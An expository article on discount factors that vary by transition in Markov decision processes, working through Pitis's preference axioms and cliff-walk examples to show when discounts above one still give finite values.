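# Discount factors greater than one on single transitions: what preference axioms allow and what follows

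## What a discount factor is and why it is usually kept below one

A discount factor is a number that sets how much a later outcome counts relative to the same outcome now. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, 100 dollars a year from now is worth 90 today, and 100 dollars two years from now is worth 81. Economists use discount factors to value firms and model saving. Computer scientists use them in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take. In both fields the textbook discount factor is a single constant below one, so each step of delay makes an outcome count for less.

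A discount factor above one raises the weight of everything that comes after the step. If it applied at every step forever, total reward would usually grow without limit. But Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derived discounting from axioms of rational choice and, in a departure from the standard model, arrived at a separate discount factor for each step. Some of these factors may exceed one, as long as their combined effect over the long run is to discount.

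### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent (the decision-maker) is in some state and takes an action. The action brings a reward, a number that is negative if the action is penalized, and leads to a next state, which may be random. The reward and the probabilities of each next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is called the Markov property. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

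Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an example of a machine that is either good or worn. The owner can keep or replace it, and the discount factor is fixed at γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Reward now + 0.9 × value of next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 1.0 | good or worn, even odds | 5.34 |
| good | replace | −0.5 | good | 4.31 |
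| worn | keep | 0.2 | worn | 4.08 |
| worn | replace | −0.5 | good | 4.31 |

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. For example, if the owner keeps a good machine, finds it worn and replaces it, and then keeps the new one, the rewards are 1, −0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return from these three steps is 1 − 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.36. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy.

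Nobody has to add up the infinite sum directly. The return from now on equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step on, and the same relation holds for values. For the best policy it reads

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and E takes the average over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation. If the best policy for the machine is to keep a good one and replace a worn one, the equation becomes two lines:

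V(good) = 1 + 0.9 × (½ V(good) + ½ V(worn))

V(worn) = −0.5 + 0.9 × V(good)

The solution is V(good) = 5.34 and V(worn) = 4.31. The last column of the table confirms the guessed policy, because the chosen action has a higher value than the alternative in each state, though only by 0.23 for a worn machine.

### What a fixed discount below one buys

With a fixed discount below one, the total stays finite. If no reward is larger in size than r_max, then no return is larger than r_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals r_max/(1−γ). For the machine, that bound is 1/(1−0.9) = 10. At γ = 0.99 it would be 100. At γ = 1 there is no bound. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever and an agent that earns 2 at every step forever both have infinite returns, so their returns no longer show which is better. Researchers set γ to 1 for tasks that end, such as a game, where the sum has finitely many terms.

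The same condition makes values easy to compute. Value iteration starts from any guess at the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Starting from zero for both states of the machine, Rawat's first four rounds give (1, 0.2), (1.54, 0.40), (1.87, 0.89) and (2.24, 1.19). The larger of the two errors falls from 5.34 to 4.34, 3.91, 3.47 and 3.12, because each round leaves at most nine tenths of it.

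This holds beyond the example. Let d be the largest difference between any two guesses V and W in any state. For a given state and action the reward cancels, so the two updated values differ by γ times an average of differences between V and W, which is at most γd. Picking the best action cannot increase this bound, because the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between matching entries. So after one update the guesses differ by at most γd in every state.

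An update with this property is a one-step contraction. By Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem, such an update has exactly one fixed point, a set of values that it leaves unchanged, and repeated updating converges to it from any starting values. Here the fixed point is the solution of the Bellman equation, so γ < 1 guarantees that a solution exists, that it is unique, and that updating converges to it at a guaranteed speed. Convergence slows as γ approaches one. For the machine, reducing the error below 0.01 takes 6 rounds at γ = 0.5, 59 at γ = 0.9 and 847 at γ = 0.99.

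### When the discount changes from step to step

A return can also be defined with a different discount factor at each step. This is useful in economics because interest rates change. In their graduate textbook *Dynamic Programming*, Sargent and Stachurski (2024) value a firm by setting each period's discount factor to 1/(1+r), where r is that period's interest rate, and multiplying each future profit by the product of all the discount factors between now and then.

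In the general case the discount belongs to a transition. The transition discount Γ(s,a) is the positive number by which taking action a in state s multiplies the value of everything that follows. For a given policy the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = r(s,a) + Γ(s,a) · E V(s′)

with a the action that the policy picks in s. Take three steps with rewards 4, 5 and 6 and transition discounts 0.8, 1.25 and 0.5, and suppose that whatever comes afterwards is worth 10. The return is

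4 + (0.8 × 5) + (0.8 × 1.25 × 6) + (0.8 × 1.25 × 0.5 × 10) = 4 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 19.

The discount of 1.25 cancels the earlier 0.8, so the third reward counts in full. The 0.5 then halves the weight of all later rewards. How much the distant future counts depends on the running product of the discounts rather than on any single one.

The standard theory can still hold when discounts vary. *AdaGamma* (2026), a reinforcement learning method in which the discount depends on the state, has an update that shrinks the largest difference between two estimates by a fixed factor below one. Once some transition discounts exceed one, a single update can enlarge that difference, and the short proof above no longer applies. One must then check whether the running products of the discounts approach zero in the long run.

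The tool for this is the spectral radius. Fix a policy and write down a matrix L with one row and one column per state, where the entry in row s and column s′ is the transition discount at s times the probability of moving from s to s′. Multiplying a list of values by L carries them back one step, with discounting and averaging done together. Multiplying by L a hundred times carries them back a hundred steps. If r is the list of rewards, the values under the policy are

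V = r + Lr + L²r + L³r + …

The spectral radius of L is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix rescales some vector without otherwise changing it. The spectral radius is the long-run growth factor per step when L is applied repeatedly. The powers of L shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius is below one, and the sum above is then finite and gives the only solution of the policy's Bellman equation. With a fixed discount, L is γ times a table of probabilities and its spectral radius is γ, so the usual condition γ < 1 is a special case.

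The more general condition allows a discount factor above one on some transitions, as a two-state example shows. Suppose an agent alternates forever between states A and B and earns 1 at every step, with a transition discount of 1.25 on leaving A and 0.5 on leaving B. A round trip multiplies the future by 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the spectral radius is the square root of 0.625, about 0.79. This is the geometric average of the two discounts, which fits Sargent and Stachurski's description of the spectral radius as a long-run geometric average of the discounts for a process that can get from any state to any other. The Bellman equations are V(A) = 1 + 1.25 V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.5 V(A), which give V(A) = 6 and V(B) = 4.

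The average describes the long run, though, and the short run can be quite different. Rawat gives a two-by-two matrix with 0.95 in both diagonal entries and 2 in the upper right corner. Its spectral radius is 0.95, so its powers eventually shrink toward zero, but their size first climbs to about 15, at the nineteenth power.

### Preferences over lotteries

So far, the discount has been a number that the modeller picks. Pitis points out that modellers have picked a constant below one mostly for practical reasons, such as precise theorems and compact task descriptions. The alternative is to start from what an agent prefers and work out which numbers represent those preferences. The main tool for this is the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

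The theorem concerns lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance a 60% chance of one outcome and a 40% chance of another. One can mix two lotteries by letting a coin, fair or biased, decide which of them to play. The version that Pitis uses has four axioms, for any lotteries p, q and r:

- Asymmetry: an agent that strictly prefers p to q does not also strictly prefer q to p.
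- Negative transitivity: an agent that does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, does not prefer p to r either.
- Independence: an agent that prefers p to q still prefers p after mixing both with r in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse. No outcome is so good or so terrible that the slightest chance of it settles every comparison.

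An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

Utilities can be derived from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z. We set the utility of X to 1 and that of Z to 0, then find the chance of X at which the agent is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble between X and Z. If that chance is 60%, the utility of Y is 0.6.

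The starting values of 1 and 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 11 and 5, which rank every lottery the same way. In general, if U represents the preferences, so does a + bU for any number a and any positive number b, and no other function does. U is therefore called "unique up to a positive affine change". The theorem puts no upper limit on b. This multiplier matters later because the transition discount enters Pitis's derivation as a factor of the same kind.

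Philosophers and economists have argued about these axioms for decades, and people regularly break them. Pitis defends only asymmetry and assumes the other three, which is reasonable for designing an agent but less so for describing human choice. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) keeps all four but applies them only to chance events in the environment, using separate axioms for the agent's own random choices.

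### Koopmans's constant discount

Economists had already derived discounting from preferences. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that a few simple postulates about how a consumer compares infinite streams of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) state the conditions more plainly in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. Consumption in the first period has to matter at least sometimes. Stationarity means that if two streams begin with the same consumption, deleting that first period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which stream the consumer prefers. The remaining intuitive condition is that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes later. Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the consumer ranks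 streams by a discounted sum of utilities with one constant discount factor between zero and one.

The discount factor is constant because of the trade-off condition. If today's consumption changed the weight on everything afterwards, the preference between two consumption plans for today and tomorrow could flip when consumption in later periods changed, which would violate the condition. The discount factor is below one because the streams being compared include those that repeat the same consumption forever, and their totals must be finite.

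Koopmans's version required preferences over all streams, which forced utility to be bounded, a consequence he had not foreseen. Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired this flaw by restricting the comparison to streams for which the distant future makes little difference to preference. Utility may then grow without limit, provided discounting outpaces the growth. At a discount factor of 0.9, utility that grows by 5% per period has a finite discounted total, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, which is below one. If utility grows by 12% per period, the total is infinite, because 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008.

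Unlike the agent in a Markov decision process, Koopmans's consumer compares fixed streams, with no chance events and no actions that change what can happen next. Every constant stream is available for comparison. An agent that acts under uncertainty, however, may face a world in which some steps cannot repeat forever. This leaves open whether such an agent's discounts must stay below one when they come from its preferences rather than the modeller's convenience.

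## The cliff walk: how preference axioms give each transition its own discount

Pitis begins with a set of preferences that look reasonable but that no fixed discount can represent. An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever in one direction, on one of three parallel paths (high, middle and low). At each step it either stays on its path or jumps down one level, and it can never climb back up. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, staying on the high path 50, and staying on the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns utilities to four walks that end up on the low path. The last column below shows the utilities that a model with a fixed discount of 0.9 gives all seven walks.

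| Walk | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| Start on the middle path, go down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on the high path, go down at once, one level per step | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the middle path, stay one step, then go down | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, stay one step, then go down | 60 | 60 |

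### Why no fixed discount fits

The model has three states, one per path, and five actions. The actions are HH, HM, MM, ML and LL, where the first letter is the walker's current path and the second is the path it takes next. Each action has its own reward, and all five share one discount factor γ.

Going down at once from the high path is worth 70, and staying one step first is worth 60. By the Bellman equation, 60 = R(HH) + 70γ, so R(HH) = 60 − 70γ. On the middle path the same two walks are worth 80 and 70, so R(MM) = 70 − 80γ.

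These rewards settle the value of never going down. A walker that stays on one path forever collects the same reward at every step, so its value is that reward divided by 1 − γ:

V(always high) = (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ) = 70 − 10/(1 − γ)

V(always middle) = (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) = 80 − 10/(1 − γ)

The always-middle walk has a value exactly 10 higher than the always-high walk for every γ from zero up to one, whereas in the original preferences its value is 50 lower.

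This is because a fixed discount γ makes one step of waiting move the value the same fraction, 1 − γ, of the way from the value of leaving now to the value of never leaving on every path. On the high path, waiting lowers the value from 70 to 60, which is half of the way to 50. On the middle path, it lowers the value from 80 to 70, which is an eighth of the way to 0. No single γ gives both fractions. With the other values unchanged, the fractions would match only if waiting a step on the middle path were worth 40 instead of 70. Most assignments of utilities won't give matching fractions, so a fixed discount won't fit them.

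Multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does not help, because it leaves both fractions unchanged. If the state also records the walk so far, rewards that depend on that record can make up for the wrong discount, but then the walker's position alone no longer determines the reward. The three-state model with γ = 0.9 gets the best plan right, which is to go down at once from any level, but it goes wrong on inferior plans.

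### What the preferences are about

Either the walker's utilities are irrational or the fixed-discount model is too narrow. To find out which, Pitis asks what a rational agent's preferences over sequential plans should look like, starting with which objects the agent should compare.

One candidate is the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions that occurs. Suppose two drivers take the same road home and arrive at the same minute, but one of them overtook a lorry on a blind bend. The trips are about equally good if we judge them only by what happened, but not if we consider what could have happened. For that, we would need to know what the reckless driver would have done if a car had appeared, and a trajectory leaves this out because it records only how chance played out. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian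 Rewards*, adds that people often do consider what could have happened, so it is unclear whether their preferences over trajectories would satisfy even asymmetry or independence.

Policies can't be ranked on their own either, because the ranking depends on where the agent is. "Always turn left" may be better than "always turn right" in one maze and worse in another.

Pitis therefore defines preferences over prospects. A prospect (s, Π) is a starting state s and a complete plan Π, considered before any chance events are resolved. The plan can depend on everything that has happened so far and can include coin tosses. Pitis compares prospects to the "temporal lotteries" in Kreps and Porteus's *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978), which studies people who care about when they learn the outcome of a gamble as well as what they win.

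### Comparing one starting point with another

A prospect has a definite place in the ranking only if that place doesn't depend on how or when the agent reached the starting state. Pitis calls this assumption Markov preference. The assumption fails for a walker that tires of the middle path after an hour there, because the walker's ranking of plans then depends on how long it has been walking.

A standard repair is to put the missing history into the state. Pitis treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same ranking of all possible plans. Markov preference then holds by construction, but a process with three states may turn into one with infinitely many, even uncountably many. Pitis also offers a more practical defence of Markov preference, which is that many learning programs have it by design because they choose based only on their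 current state.

A second difficulty is that the walker never chooses where to start. On the high path it can choose between staying and jumping, but it can't choose between being on the high path and being on the low one. Yet the utilities 50, 0 and 100 compare those two positions. Pitis handles this with the "veil of ignorance", which John Harsanyi and John Rawls used in moral and political philosophy, where people choose social arrangements without knowing what position they will occupy. Here the agent starts in an imaginary state before all the others, where it can choose any lottery over prospects. Markov preference then lets us delete the imaginary state from the history without changing the ranking.

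The choice is partly real for the agent's designer, who can set the agent's internal memory, and with it the agent's beliefs about its own past, to anything. But Pitis concedes that preferences over prospects are hard to observe in practice.

### Three axioms about planning

The first four of Pitis's seven axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms applied to lotteries over prospects. They give each prospect a utility U(s, Π). Only the other three axioms connect what an agent wants today with what it will want tomorrow.

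**Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** If two plans produce the same stochastic process from a given starting state, the agent is indifferent between them. From the low path, a plan that would jump off the high path and a plan that would stay on it produce the same walk, because the walker can never reach the high path. The plan aΠ takes action a now and follows Π afterwards. The axiom guarantees that its utility from state s, U(s, aΠ), does not depend on what the agent would have done at this step in some other state.

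Someone might still reject the axiom. A designer could want a robot that would stop at a cliff edge even if it will certainly never come near one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, discuss a two-state case of this kind from earlier work by David Abel and colleagues. The only acceptable policy takes one specific action in the right-hand state, but an agent following it always stays in the left-hand state. No reward that depends only on the latest step can make that policy better than one that differs only in the right-hand state, since the two behave identically. If the agent has any chance of reaching the right-hand state, the two policies produce different stochastic processes and the axiom does not apply. Pitis later made the axiom unnecessary by defining a prospect as the stochastic process itself.

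**Dynamic consistency** requires the agent to rank possible continuations in the same order before it acts and just afterwards. Let T(s,a) be the lottery over next states after action a in state s. The agent prefers (s, aΠ) to (s, aΩ) if and only if it prefers (T(s,a), Π) to (T(s,a), Ω).

An example from Pitis's 2023 paper breaks this axiom. Each day an agent either works or plays, and it adds up two kinds of value. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount of 0.5 on future play. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount of 0.9 on future work. Playing today and then working forever is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working forever and 3.18 for playing two days before working. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, it faces the original choice again and reverses its plan, because playing for one more day is again worth 3.20 and starting work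 is worth 3.00. The agent puts off work every day and ends up playing forever, for a value of 1.00.

The agent can avoid this by remembering that it has already played and giving less weight to play from then on. But its preferences then depend on its history, so they satisfy the axioms only if the state includes that memory.

Dynamic consistency requires an agent's preferences to stay the same after it takes an action, but they may change once the next state is known. Suppose two next states are equally likely, and Π is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second, while Ω is worth 4 in both. The agent prefers Π before the state is known, because Π is worth 5 on average, but prefers Ω if the second state occurs. These preferences are consistent, and the agent would do better with a plan that follows Π in the first state and Ω in the second.

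Pitis compares dynamic consistency to Koopmans' stationarity condition. Both conditions constrain the order of preferences but not their strength. An agent may care a lot today about which of two plans it follows tomorrow and care only a little when tomorrow comes, as long as it prefers the same plan both times. Because the strength of a preference can change in this way, each action can have its own discount.

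**Horizon continuity** requires U(s, ΠₙΩ) to approach U(s, Π) as n grows, where ΠₙΩ is the plan that follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω. In the cliff example, let Π be staying on the high path and Ω be going down. Going down immediately has utility 70. Waiting one, two or three steps first gives 60, 55 or 52.5, approaching 50, the utility of staying forever. On the middle path, the corresponding utilities are 80, 70, 61.25 and about 53.6. They fall towards 0 more slowly than the high-path utilities approach 50, but are down to about 0.1 after 50 steps.

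A walker that cares only about reaching the low path eventually would break this axiom. Going down after n steps is worth 100 to it however large n is, and never going down is worth 0, so the values do not approach 0 as n grows. The axiom is meant to prevent the endless delay that such preferences allow. For this walker, "stay one step, then go down" is an optimal plan, but an agent that keeps repeating the plan's first step never arrives.

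Pitis uses horizon continuity to exclude this. Suppose some plan is optimal from every state. After its first step, restarting the plan is at least as good as continuing it, because the plan is also optimal from the new state. By dynamic consistency, taking the first step and then restarting is at least as good as following the original plan. The agent can repeat this replacement any number of times, and horizon continuity extends the result to infinitely many repetitions. So if there is an optimal plan, there is also an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

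For clarity, Pitis states horizon continuity in terms of utilities, unlike the other axioms, which are stated directly in terms of preferences. Bowling and colleagues, whose axioms concern finite histories, deal with an infinite future differently. They compare two policies at every finite length and check which one is ahead from some point on. This rule allows agents that maximize their average reward, to whom no finite delay matters.

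### The representation theorem

Pitis's main theorem states that for an agent satisfying these axioms there are a reward R(s,a) and a positive number Γ(s,a), for each state and action, such that for every plan Π

U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) · E U(s′, Π)

This is the Bellman equation with a transition discount, now derived from the agent's preferences.

To prove it, fix a state s and an action a, and define two numbers for each plan Π that could follow. The first, F(Π) = U(s, aΠ), is the plan's utility as the agent judges it before acting. The second, G(Π) = E U(s′, Π), is its expected utility just after the action, averaged over the possible next states s′.

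Dynamic consistency requires F and G to put all plans in the same order, including plans that involve coin tosses. Suppose three plans have G-values of 0, 10 and 20 and F-values of 0, 1 and 4, so both scales rank them the same way. A coin toss between the worst plan and the best has an average G of 10, the same as the middle plan, but an average F of 2, which is higher than the middle plan's 1. The agent would prefer the coin toss to the middle plan before acting and be indifferent between them afterwards, which violates dynamic consistency.

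Now take two plans, B and W, with B the better one. For any plan Π that ranks between them there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Π and a gamble that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. The same p must serve before and after the action. Utilities average over gambles, so

G(Π) = G(W) + p · [G(B) − G(W)]

F(Π) = F(W) + p · [F(B) − F(W)]

Solving the first line for p and putting the result into the second gives

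F(Π) = F(W) + β · [G(Π) − G(W)], where β = [F(B) − F(W)] / [G(B) − G(W)].

A plan outside the range from W to B obeys the same formula, by the same argument with the roles exchanged. So F is a constant plus β times G, as the uniqueness part of the expected utility theorem requires. β is positive because F and G are both higher at B than at W. We define Γ(s,a) = β and R(s,a) = F(W) − βG(W). Neither depends on Π, and the argument works for any s and a, which proves the theorem.

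The proof does not bound the slope by one. The slope is the difference that the choice between B and W makes before the action, divided by the difference it makes afterwards. Agreement about which plan is better requires only that this ratio be positive. The proof does not use horizon continuity.

The proof does rely on the agent not caring whether a coin lands just before the action or just after it. Kreps and Porteus show that preferences about timing can be coherent, and an agent that has them need not obey the straight-line formula. This affects one of Pitis's later restatements, in the 2026 paper on partly random agents. There Pitis removes coin tosses from the plans, allows only lotteries that pick a plan before the agent starts, and writes that the old proof applies unchanged. But dynamic consistency in that paper, as written, compares only unmixed plans, so the scales 0, 1, 4 and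 0, 10, 20 would satisfy it. The proof works if we extend the axiom to lotteries over plans, which seems to be the intention.

Other writers have used the same step in different settings. In *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, Epstein (1983) assumed that what people consume today does not affect how they rank gambles about later consumption. The utilities for any two levels of consumption today must then rank those gambles the same way, so they differ by a positive affine change. The resulting discount depends on today's consumption, and Epstein had to assume separately that utility is bounded to bring it below one. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, starts from a "memorylessness" axiom on trajectories and derives a process in which each step adds a reward and multiplies all later ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*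 (2025) drops the continuity axiom, so that some goals can take absolute priority over others, and obtains the same recursion with lists of numbers for utilities and matrices for discounts. It also allows a discount of zero, for an event after which nothing matters to the agent.

Epstein's paper also identifies the extra condition needed for a constant discount, which is that gambles over consumption in the first two periods keep their ranking whatever follows. This resembles the trade-off condition behind Koopmans's constant discount, and Pitis's axioms include no counterpart. For example, an agent might have to choose between two steps that lead to the same future. One has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and the other has no reward and a discount of 0.875. If the future is worth 20, the first step is better, 35 to 17.5. If the future is worth 100, the second is better, 87.5 to 75.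 An agent with variable discounts may reasonably accept less now to protect a valuable future, but Epstein's condition would forbid this.

### Rewards and discounts for the cliff

The 0.5 and 0.875 in that example come from the cliff. In a supplement, Pitis gives one set of rewards and transition discounts that reproduces all the walker's utilities:

| Action | Reward R | Transition discount Γ |
|---|---|---|
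| LL: stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| ML: jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| MM: stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| HM: jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| HH: stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

The low path forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, as it should be. We can check three of the other walks:

- High path forever: U = 25 + 0.5U, so U = 50.
- One step on the middle path, then down: 0 + 0.875 × (−10 + 0.9 × 100) = 0.875 × 80 = 70.
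- One step on the high path, then down: 25 + (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 0.9 × −10) + (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 100) = 25 − 1 − 4.5 + 40.5 = 60.

Walking the middle path forever gives a reward of 0 at every step, so its utility is 0, well below that of the high path. The reversal, which the fixed discount caused, is gone, and the walker's preferences satisfy all seven axioms.

Pitis notes that other tables would also work, because only some of the entries are forced. The ratio of stakes fixes Γ(HH). Before a step along the high path, going down afterwards is worth 60 − 50 = 10 more than staying forever. After the step it is worth 70 − 50 = 20 more, so the discount is 10/20 = 0.5. For MM the ratio is 70/80 = 0.875. The low path has only one possible future, so there is nothing to compare, and any positive discount would work for LL as long as the reward makes the total 100. ML's discount is free in the same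 way.

The two forced discounts don't depend on the veil of ignorance, because each comes from comparing only walks that start on the same path. The discount for HM does, since doubling the utilities of all walks that start on the middle path, while leaving those from the high path unchanged, would halve Γ(HM). So a reader who rejects the imaginary choice between starting points as too fanciful still has to accept two different discounts, 0.5 and 0.875.

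The example proves that discounts must vary, but not that any must exceed one, since all five in the table are below one. A discount above one is still possible. The table implies that jumping from the high path to the middle and staying there is worth −2, though Pitis's original list gives no utility for this walk. If it were worth −18, Γ(HM) would be (70 + 18)/80 = 1.1. The walker can make that jump only once, so the larger discount cannot compound and horizon continuity still holds.

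Staying on the high path is different because the walker can do it repeatedly. Suppose one step along the high path followed by going down were worth 90 instead of 60. The ratio of stakes would be (90 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 2, which the theorem's formula would allow. But two steps of waiting would then be worth 130 and three steps 210, moving ever further from the 50 that the walker gets for staying forever, so horizon continuity would fail. On this cliff the walker is certain to stay on the high path for as long as it chooses to, and that certainty keeps Γ(HH) below one. Pitis's second version of the example removes that certainty by making the path slippery.

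## The slippery cliff path: a discount of 1.2 with a finite value

In the supplement, Pitis changes the high path in two ways. An agent that tries to stay on it now succeeds half of the time and otherwise slides down to the middle path, and the transition discount for trying, Γ(HH), rises from 0.5 to 1.2. The reward for trying is still 25, and the other rewards and discounts are unchanged. Each attempt to stay therefore makes everything that follows count for 20% more, whether or not the agent slips.

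Consider the plan of trying to stay for as long as possible and going down to the low path right after a slip. Going down at once from the middle path is worth 80. Let U be the value of the whole plan. After one attempt the agent is equally likely to be back where it started, with U ahead of it, or on the middle path, with 80 ahead of it:

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6U

So 0.4U = 73, and U = 182.5.

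On the original cliff, the best plan from the high path was to jump at once, which was worth 70. Now the best plan is to hold on, and the high path is worth more than the low path, which is worth 100. The gain comes from the change in discount, because with the slippery footing and the old discount of 0.5, holding on would be worth only 60.

### Why the value is finite

If we keep replacing U on the right-hand side by 73 + 0.6U, the equation unrolls into a series:

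U = 73 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 73/0.4 = 182.5

A single attempt contributes 73, which is the reward of 25 plus 48 for the even chance of a slip (1.2 × 0.5 × 80). The agent makes another attempt after n attempts only if it has not slipped, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. By then the discounts have multiplied to 1.2ⁿ, and the product of the two is 0.6ⁿ.

Along the one trajectory on which the agent never slips, nothing shrinks. The rewards count as 25, 30, 36, 43.2 and so on, and their total after n steps is 125 × (1.2ⁿ − 1), which is about 650 after 10 steps and 1.1 million after 50. But the chance of 50 successes in a row is less than one in a quadrillion, and the chance of never slipping is zero. All other trajectories under this plan contain a slip and have a finite return:

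| First slip on attempt | Probability | Return | Probability × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 121.0 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 170.2 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 229.2 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 385.1 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,144.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 7,734.2 | 0.007 |

With the missing rows filled in, the last column adds up to 182.5. Returns have no upper limit, but very lucky runs are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Three quarters of all runs return less than 182.5.

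The same calculation works for other numbers. If an attempt has reward R and discount Γ, succeeds with probability p, and otherwise leads to a plan worth X, then

U = [R + Γ(1 − p)X] × [1 + Γp + (Γp)² + …]

If the first bracket is positive, the value is finite exactly when Γp < 1, where Γ is the discount and p is the probability of staying. At p = 0.5, the discount must be below 2. At p = 0.9, it must be below 1.11. At p = 1, the case of the original cliff, it must be below 1.

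The slippery cliff also has to satisfy horizon continuity. If the agent plans to hold on for n steps and then jump if it is still on the high path, the plan is worth 70, 115, 142 and 158.2 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The distance to 182.5 is multiplied by 0.6 with each extra step, so the values converge, as the axiom requires. Pitis writes that the axiom holds here by an argument similar to the one for the original cliff. That argument relied on every discount being below one, so it needs a small change. Each attempt to stay on the high path multiplies the weight on still being there by 0.6 (probability times discount). An agent that leaves the high path never returns to it, and the discounts on the lower paths are at most 0.9. So under any plan, what happens after step n contributes less and less as n grows.

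### A solution that is not a value

It is not enough that the endless trajectory has probability zero. Raise Γ(HH) to 2.2 and leave everything else alone. The agent still slips sooner or later with certainty, and the equation for holding on becomes

U = 25 + 2.2 × (0.5U + 40) = 113 + 1.1U

The solution, U = −1130, is negative, so it can't be the value of a plan in which each attempt has a reward of 25 and each slip leads to something worth 80. The expected discounted sum is 113 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + …), which is about 1,800 after ten attempts and 131,500 after fifty. It grows without limit because the multiplier now more than doubles with each attempt, while the chance of staying still only halves.

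The negative number comes from using the formula 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x), which holds only when x is between −1 and 1, outside that range. At x = 1.1 the right-hand side is −10, and 113 × −10 = −1130. As the discount rises towards 2, the true value climbs to 2,020 at 1.9 and 20,920 at 1.99. At 2 the equation becomes U = 105 + U, which has no solution. Above 2 the equation has a solution again, but with the wrong sign.

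Horizon continuity rules this solution out. Holding on for n steps and then jumping is now worth 70, 190, 322 and 467.2 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and these values get further from −1130 as n grows.

It is no accident that the false solution is negative. Count the 80 for a slip as part of the attempt, so that each attempt pays 113 and multiplies what follows by 1.1. If some number J that is not negative solved the equation, then unrolling it n times would give

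J = (the first n terms of the sum) + 1.1ⁿ × J

The last term is not negative, so J would be at least as large as every partial sum, which is impossible for a finite J because the partial sums grow without bound. Bertsekas (2016), in *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming*, proves the general version for any finite number of states, where the agent minimizes costs. If all per-step terms are positive and the powers of the policy's matrix do not converge to zero, the total is infinite from at least one state, and any solution has at least one negative entry. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, prove a matching result for discounts that follow a random process. Under standard regularity conditions, if the rewards stay between two positive constants, the expected discounted sum is finite if and only if the spectral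 radius is below one.

When all the per-step terms are positive, one can solve the equation and look for negative entries. This check fails with negative rewards. If an attempt had a reward of −200 instead of 25, the equation at discount 2.2 would be U = −112 + 1.1U. Its solution is +1,120, but the actual sum diverges to minus infinity.

### Pitis's theorem on vanishing powers

With three states, we need the matrix L from the first section, whose entries are transition discounts times transition probabilities. For the plan worth 182.5 it is

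| From | To high | To middle | To low |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| middle | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| low | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The top row of L sums to 1.2. In the second power of L, that row sums to 1.26, and the sum then falls with each higher power, dropping below one at the seventh. All entries below the diagonal are zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0.6, 0 and 0.9, and the spectral radius is 0.9. The 0.9 comes from the low path and the 0.6 from the action with a discount of 1.2, so in the long run that action fades faster than the ordinary walk at the bottom of the cliff.

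Other policies that depend only on the current state (stationary policies) have different matrices, but the diagonal entries are at most 0.6, 0.875 and 0.9, so the powers of L converge to zero for all of them. Pitis's Theorem 4 derives this property from preferences, without using the discounts.

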